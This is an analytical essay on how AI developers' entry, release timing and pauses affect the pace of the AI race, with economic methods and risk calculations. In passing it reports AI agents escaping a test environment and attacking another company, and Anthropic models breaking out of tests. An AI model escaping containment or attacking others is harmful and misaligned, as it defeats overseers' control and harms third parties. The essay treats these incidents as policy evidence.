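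A short calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose spending on AI grows by 20 per cent a year until a popular chatbot appears and by 70 per cent a year afterwards. The second figure is close to the growth in the big cloud companies' capital spending since March 2023, and the first is invented. If the chatbot appears three and a half months later, spending at every later date is lower by a factor of

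(1.2/1.7)^(3.5/12) ≈ 0.90

So spending is about 10 per cent lower and runs 2.3 months behind. The lag is shorter than three and a half months because spending still grows during the wait, but more slowly.

The calculation assumes that a chatbot launched in March would have been just as popular. OpenAI had demonstrated one at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, and almost nobody noticed. OpenAI's staff also underestimated ChatGPT's popularity by a factor of twenty or more. People could use ChatGPT for free, whereas OpenAI first offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT to paying subscribers. The boom might therefore have started more slowly in March, but a delay of several years is hard to believe, since Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots.

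The evidence is even weaker on how the release affected the date of advanced AI. Christiano guesses that only about half of any early gain lasts, but interviewing people about November 2022 can't show whether he is right. If he is, a boom that began three and a half months early would bring powerful AI forward by less than two months.

### Plans, prices and comparison groups

The ChatGPT estimate comes from testimony and a comparison with a planned date. Both methods work best when somebody wrote the plan down before the event and the company kept to similar plans at other times. If a developer usually releases models two months late, an analyst should add two months to the planned date before subtracting the actual release date. Internal budgets and training schedules would allow the same comparison for investment and research, but companies publish them less often than release dates.

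Economists also use statistical methods, and each has trouble with this case.

An event study measures how far a share price moves on the day of some news, beyond what would be expected from the market's movement. Suppose a company's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market. If the market falls 2 per cent on the day a competitor releases a model, the shares should fall 3 per cent. If they fall 15 per cent, the other 12 percentage points are the estimated effect of the release, provided there was no other news about the company. Event studies need a surprise with a clear date. Investors did not know about the rumours about Anthropic, and ChatGPT's importance became clear only in the days and weeks after its release. Even a reliable result would show what investors expected companies to earn, which may differ from what those companies then spend.

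Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If capital spending grew by 30 per cent at the cloud companies after ChatGPT and by 10 per cent at large firms in other industries, the estimate is 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes influences that both groups share, such as interest rates. It cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, which came out about one financial quarter later, in March 2023, and affected the same companies. The 20 points would therefore measure the whole boom, including any part that GPT-4 would have started without ChatGPT.

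When no single company makes a good comparison, a synthetic control combines several. Suppose a cloud company's spending was growing by 20 per cent a year before the event, a drug maker's by 10 and an airline's by 30. An equal mix of the drug maker and the airline also grew by 20 per cent, so the analyst uses the mix to predict what the cloud company would have spent without the event. If the mix's spending then grows by 18 per cent and the cloud company's by 40, the estimated effect is 22 percentage points. To check for luck, the analyst repeats the exercise for every company in the comparison pool, as if each had experienced the event. If the pool has nineteen companies and none shows as large a gap, the cloud company ranks first of twenty, which would happen by chance one time in twenty.

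ChatGPT probably had very little effect on investment by drug makers and airlines, though their spending depends on quite different things from a cloud company's. For research, there is no similarly unaffected group.

| Method | Product releases | Investment | Research capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and testimony | Good when people describe the same decision independently | Good for single deals, poor for an industry's total | Possible with internal research plans |
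| Comparison with planned dates | The best method if the plan came first | Possible with earlier budgets or contracts | Possible with earlier training schedules |
| Event study | Weak, because there are few releases | Shows investors' expectations, not spending | No |
| Difference-in-differences or synthetic control | Weak, because rivals affect one another | Can estimate the size of a whole boom | Hardly ever, for lack of an unaffected developer |

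### Studies of release timing

There is still little statistical work on frontier release dates. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) offers a model, predictions and examples. In the model, a product improves the longer a firm works on it, but the first firm to release takes a larger share of the market. A firm releases as soon as going first with a poor product is as profitable as following later with a good one.

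In Qi's main example, the first firm gets 70 per cent of the market and the others share the remaining 30. A firm with no rivals would work on its product for 2.40 units of time, but with two firms the first release comes after 0.38. Qi's formulas give about 0.17 for three firms and 0.11 for four, because each extra firm leaves less for those that follow. If a third competitor cut development time by more than half, the effect ought to be visible in companies' schedules.

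Qi also predicts that releases will come in clusters, and regards November 2025 as the most striking confirmation. He counts four frontier models released within six days. But by the dates he gives, the cluster lasted up to twelve days: xAI released its model on the 17th, Google on the 18th and Anthropic on the 24th, while OpenAI's release ran from the 12th to the 24th.

Four releases in twelve days could be a coincidence. If each of four companies released one model at a random time in every 90-day period, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of at least one such cluster in eighteen months. If each released one every 45 days, the chance would be about 50 per cent. So the chance depends on whether minor updates count as releases. Companies might also release together because they received the same new chips at about the same time, or because they all wanted to finish before Christmas.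 In a version of Qi's model where one firm develops faster than the other, the slower one releases later, so the absence of a cluster would be only weak evidence against the theory.

He also cites the shrinking gaps between releases as evidence. By his dates, GPT-3.5 came out 29 months after GPT-3, and GPT-4 only four months after that. But according to Schulman, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training GPT-3.5. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from OpenAI waiting most of 2022 to put GPT-3.5 in a chatbot. All three models were also OpenAI's, and better funding or better methods could have shortened the gap between them as easily as competition.

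Qi predicts that incumbents speed up after a new developer enters. As evidence, he cites the fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek released R1 and Epoch AI's count of more than 30 very large models from 12 developers by mid-2025. Neither compares an incumbent's schedule before and after an entry. Such a comparison is possible for OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out when the company had planned.

### Whether removals reveal more than entries

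A developer's sudden disappearance may be easier to learn from than its arrival. A new company takes years to reach the frontier, and its rivals may respond to rumours before it has a product, so their response has no single start date. A court or a government, by contrast, can remove a competitor overnight. If it does so for reasons unrelated to the rivals' plans, the removal is a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes one thing, much as a researcher would.

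Removing a developer does not simply reverse the effects of its entry. Suppose an incumbent spends 100 units a year before a newcomer arrives and 140 afterwards, because the newcomer has shown that a new method works. If the newcomer then closes, the incumbent still knows about the method and might cut its spending only to 130. The entry added 40 units, but an analyst who looked only at the removal would estimate that it had added 10. The newcomer's engineers and chips would also go to other companies, which could raise those companies' output even though they now had one less competitor and so less reason to hurry.

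A merger would avoid part of this problem. If two developers merged and kept all their staff and chips, their combined inputs would stay the same while the number of competitors fell by one. Changes at a third company would then be better evidence of how it responds to competition. In late 2023, according to Reuters, OpenAI's directors briefly spoke to Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. The companies did not merge, so there is no record of how Google would have reacted.

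### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government removed Claude Fable 5, a frontier model Anthropic had released earlier that month, from the market for almost three weeks. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers.

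On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It switched both models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Aydoğan Ağlarcı reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) that Anthropic named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of those models. National Law Review describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

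The government eased some of the limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on the 30th, after Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks. Users began to get Fable back the next day.

At least one rival changed its release. On 26 June Altman said that OpenAI would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to selected partners whom the administration had approved. He said the government had asked for the limited release, and Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, also attribute it to pressure from the Trump administration. An analyst who knew only the dates might wrongly conclude that OpenAI slowed down because it had lost a competitor, as it would if the two companies' efforts were strategic complements.

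This makes the episode unusable as a test of competition. A natural experiment would have removed Anthropic's model and left OpenAI free to respond. But the government acted on both companies, so we cannot infer from the change at OpenAI how it would have behaved if only Fable had disappeared. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or any other developer brought a release forward to take advantage of Fable's absence.

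The removal was also too small and too short to be very informative. Fable had been on sale for less than two weeks, so rivals had had little time to change their plans in response and had little to reverse when it was removed. Anthropic stayed in the market with its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and was negotiating to bring Fable back. A competitor deciding how many chips to order for 2027 had no reason to plan for Anthropic's absence. It might have moved an announcement by a few days, but outsiders could detect that only if they knew the original date.

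The suspension would be more useful for studying customers, because there are many of them and most have little effect on one another. A researcher with billing records could compare businesses that had moved to Fable with similar businesses that had stayed on Opus. If OpenAI's share of spending rose from 20 to 35 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 23 in the second, the suspension would have shifted about 12 percentage points of the first group's spending to OpenAI. This comparison would fairly measure how readily customers replace a missing product over three weeks, but it would not show whether OpenAI's researchers could have built Fable, or how soon.

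## Entering or holding back in order to influence rivals

Anthropic's founders expected their company to make its rivals more careful, an effect that the condition h/H < d − r leaves out. If they were right, entry could lower total risk even if it sped up every developer.

### The case for competing at the frontier

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that built AI carefully could bring the overall risk below what it would be without the company. It could publish safety methods for other developers to adopt, and analyses of danger that help governments oversee the industry. Its responsible practices would also attract good staff, so competitors would have to match those practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

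Amodei describes how this works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this dynamic but suspects that some recruits name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and he has an interest in being believed. His account is still plausible, because a practice that costs less than a higher salary is worth copying. For the same reason, rivals will copy cheap practices sooner than expensive ones, and delaying a model is very expensive.

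The claim about governments rests mainly on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, in which the company promised to add stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. Anthropic (2026) says that such policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, likewise describes developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for those rules. But lawmakers could also have worked from OpenAI's or Google's framework, so Anthropic's contribution depends partly on whether those companies would have written theirs without Anthropic.

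Anthropic has always argued that safety researchers need strong models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that this was much less true in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and says that today's models are an almost endless source of insight. This is a good argument for doing safety research at the frontier now, but it weakens part of the case for entering in 2021, because Anthropic spent its first years competing at the frontier when researchers could learn relatively little about the worst dangers from its models. Its defenders can answer that reaching the frontier takes time, so the company had to start early to be there when the models became worth studying.

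Amodei also argues that declining to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers. That is a reason for democratic countries to have frontier developers, but the United States already had OpenAI and Google when Anthropic entered.

### What the critics say it added

Critics say that Anthropic's entry added a competitor, drew talent and money into the race, and made frontier development respectable among people who would otherwise have shunned it. thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top". He believes Anthropic's safety standard is still far too low. If so, rivals who match it have not improved enough to offset the extra speed.

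Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a leading company can pull others upward more strongly, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Its decision to withhold Claude in 2022 is a good example. But even while Anthropic was holding back, rumours of the chatbot seem to have hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT.

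The charge about respectability recalls Glover's scientist, whose presence makes weapons research look more acceptable to colleagues. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's reputation for safety was part of the attraction, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He was already doing the same work at OpenAI, so his move mostly shifted labour from one developer to another. The reputation adds labour to the race only when it persuades someone who would otherwise have refused frontier work. Anthropic could find out how common such people are by asking its staff anonymously what they would have done instead.

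Anthropic's best reply is that OpenAI and Google were already racing, so a third company sped up the race only a little, while no leading developer was setting an example on safety. The critics' best answer is that competition also changes the company setting the example. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe, citing its rivals' behaviour as a main reason.

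### Whether rivals followed Anthropic's example

Anthropic's main evidence for the race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic.

Governments were pressing all of these companies to publish safety policies at the time. Britain asked leading developers to publish theirs before the AI summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out a few days before a second summit, in Seoul, where companies promised to publish such documents. Both frameworks might therefore have appeared at about the time they did even without Anthropic.

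The order of publication is only weak evidence for the race to the top. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that both rivals would publish by May 2024 if they were responding to Anthropic as well as to governments, and a 60 per cent chance if they were responding to governments alone. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident that Anthropic's example mattered should then be 57 per cent confident (0.8/1.4) after seeing both publish.

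Internal documents would give better evidence of whether OpenAI imitated Anthropic. If OpenAI had a draft framework before 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its own, it was probably going to adopt one anyway. If OpenAI's staff first proposed a framework in October and cited Anthropic's, or complained that they were losing recruits because of it, imitation becomes much more likely. A rival that copied a detail Anthropic had invented, and that no government had asked for, was following Anthropic at least on that detail. An analyst could also look at developers that faced the same government pressure but did not compete with Anthropic for staff or customers. If they adopted frameworks just as quickly, government pressure is the better explanation.

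Anthropic also says that some companies introduced filters similar to its own to block bioweapons requests. This may be a better test of Anthropic's influence if no government had requested such filters, although companies whose models reached the same dangerous level might have thought of the same remedy on their own.

Even proof that OpenAI copied Anthropic's policy would not show that Anthropic had to exist for such a policy to be written. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have written a similar policy there, and Google might have copied it.

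A second case arose in September 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that in July about 1,200 AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do this too. He added that slowing development had been a major topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

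Anthropic's announcement almost certainly determined the day Altman made his promise. OpenAI may have accepted outside evaluators anyway, since its own accident had given it a strong reason to. But a general discussion of pace is not a plan to let outsiders in, so the promise is still better evidence for the race to the top than the frameworks are. OpenAI's minutes from August would show whether anyone there had already proposed letting evaluators in.

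### A break-even calculation

Suppose entry brings a dangerous capability forward by m months, and each month of lost preparation adds v percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Entry then lowers the overall risk only if its other effects reduce that chance by more than

m × v

percentage points. If m = 6 and v = 0.5, they have to reduce it by more than 3 points. Only reductions that nobody else would have achieved count towards this.

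Statements by Anthropic staff give a rough idea of v. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. If eighteen extra months would halve a risk of 10 per cent, they would lower it by 5 percentage points, or about 0.28 points a month. If the risk is 20 per cent, each month would lower it by about 0.56 points.

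Estimates of m vary far more. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His guess about how much of an early gain lasts implies that the early release of ChatGPT brought it forward by less than two months. In Gan's model, a third laboratory shortens the final period before superhuman AI by almost ten months. None of these estimates is for Anthropic, but they show how wide the plausible range is. The table assumes that v is 0.5 and that an entrant's good influence lowers the risk by 2 points.

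| Months brought forward (m) | Risk added by acceleration | Overall effect of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 points | Lowers risk by 1.95 points |
| 2 | 1 point | Lowers risk by 1 point |
| 4 | 2 points | None |
| 6 | 3 points | Raises risk by 1 point |
| 10 | 5 points | Raises risk by 3 points |

The highest value of m here is a hundred times the lowest, while the two values of v differ by a factor of two. An entrant's good influence is also hard to measure, but if it is worth 2 points, the verdict depends on whether m is above or below four months. No existing evidence can establish that for a whole company. People who are confident that Anthropic's founding was good or bad usually have a confident view of m.

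The formula gives every month the same weight, though a month just before the dangerous capability arrives is probably worth more than one several years earlier. It also leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who counts such lives will accept a somewhat larger m.

### Why leaving does not undo entering

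A founder who doesn't know m could enter, watch how her rivals react, and leave if they speed up too much, but leaving would not fully undo her effect on them. It would remove some future competition, but it would not restore the months already lost, because rivals would keep the methods they had learned from her and the data centres they had built to compete with her.

Suppose entry is equally likely to lower the risk by 3 points or to raise it by 5. If leaving would undo the whole increase, the developer would leave in the bad case, and entry would lower the risk by 1.5 points on average. If leaving would undo only 1 of the 5 points, the bad case would still raise the risk by 4 points, and entry would raise it by half a point on average. A plan to leave if things go badly is therefore a much weaker reason to enter than it seems.

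Someone can therefore think founding Anthropic was a mistake and still want the company to continue, because closing it would remove its safety research while its rivals kept most of what they had gained. But a good argument for staying in the race in 2026 does not show that entering was right in 2021. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping at that point would slow the race less than staying out would have, though a leading developer's public withdrawal might alarm governments, which a founder's decision not to start a company could not do.

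### From a pledge to pause to conditional promises

Developers that hold back also do so partly to influence their rivals. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

Anthropic abandoned that approach on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do its safety research. The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

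Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the danger was low, but the tests did not show that the danger was high. According to a RAND report it cites, some of the security it had planned for later models was "currently not possible" for any company. The old promise might therefore have required a very long pause. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not reached the threshold, and outsiders would have found that decision hard to dispute because the tests were so ambiguous.

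thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. But the race to the top depends on rivals and recruits believing what the company promises, and they now have reason to discount any promise that may become expensive.

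The new policy has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It will also make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt as easily as a competitor did, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

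Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. A promise that depends on "all competitors" also becomes less likely to take effect as more developers enter. If each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that they all are falls from 64 per cent with two competitors to 33 per cent with five.

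### Pausing alone

Anthropic discussed a pause more directly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that it would expect to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. The day before, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lawfare agreed with Anthropic that a single laboratory's pause would accomplish little.

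The break-even calculation also applies to restraint. If one developer stops for a year and this delays a dangerous capability by two months, the pause lowers the risk by 1 point at v = 0.5. The pause is worthwhile if the developer's lost influence over its rivals raises the risk by less than that. If a common rule delayed every developer's progress by a year, the risk would fall by 6 points and no developer would fall behind its rivals. A pause by one developer therefore achieves much less than a common rule, but it still has some effect. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent when one of three laboratories almost stops.

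Supporters of a unilateral pause think its main effect would be political. They note that governments took notice when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in the spring, and argue that a three-month halt would put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google to follow. Sceptics reply that Mythos posed a specific danger that officials could easily understand, and that a company can make such a dramatic gesture only once, but nobody has tested either side's prediction.

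OpenAI did hold back on its own that summer. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. It has since released Astra and remains one of the leading developers, so a company can pause briefly without losing its place. We can learn less from the episode about how rivals respond. Anthropic also paused some evaluations, but it was not simply following OpenAI's example, because its own models had broken out of tests, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

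Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In Stanciuc's account, he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He said researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. When every company reasons this way, the belief that rivals would continue may be true only because the rivals hold it too. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon wanted the laboratories to coordinate and suggested that this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

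He acknowledged that leaving would not by itself slow the race. Anthropic could presumably replace most of his work. But his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so he probably influenced the debate more by leaving than he would have by staying quietly.

Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger, and that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The two men can agree on the facts and both be right about their own jobs, because losing a pretraining researcher reduces the company's capacity to build stronger models, while losing its head of alignment science would reduce its safety research.

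### Rules that bind everyone

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe while continuing to train them.

Under his three-step plan, Anthropic would first admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that only the first step is a commitment, and that it is credible because Anthropic gives up money, confidentiality and freedom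 by taking it. The other steps are demands that would also bind its competitors.

| | When a developer slows down | If a rival carries on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional restraint | When it cannot make its own model safe | It slows down anyway and may lose its lead | Anthropic's policy until February 2026 |
| Conditional promise | When it has evidence that rivals are also careful | It may carry on too | Anthropic's appendix and its June statement |
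| Binding common rule | When the law requires it | The government can punish the rival | The legislation Amodei outlined in November |

A conditional promise can help when companies would all slow down if they trusted one another, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, but it cannot slow a company that prefers to race whatever the others do. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's argument that regulation is the most effective method because it covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

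The magazine objects that such rules would create a cartel and burden newcomers most. The objection has merit, because a rule that raises the cost of entry protects Anthropic's profits whether or not Amodei is sincere. But in most of the racing models, having fewer entrants also reduces the danger, so keeping newcomers out could improve safety even though it hurts customers. Lawmakers could limit the harm to competition by applying the rules only to developers near the frontier.

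Companies cannot easily make such an agreement by themselves. Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat a pact to slow development as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A law that bound each company separately would avoid most of this problem.

Rules also need penalties. Karpf (2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government backs those supervisors with serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. According to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September,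 but it was voluntary. In November, Amodei called for laws to require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

A limit on the speed of AI development is hard to enforce if nobody can measure that speed. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, which is why Amodei's first step matters to the others. But China would have to admit evaluators too before a global limit could rely on them.

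A rule also has to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, not just their release. Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not delay the date when a developer first has a dangerous capability or reduce accidents inside the companies. About 95 per cent of the agents in the July incident ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.
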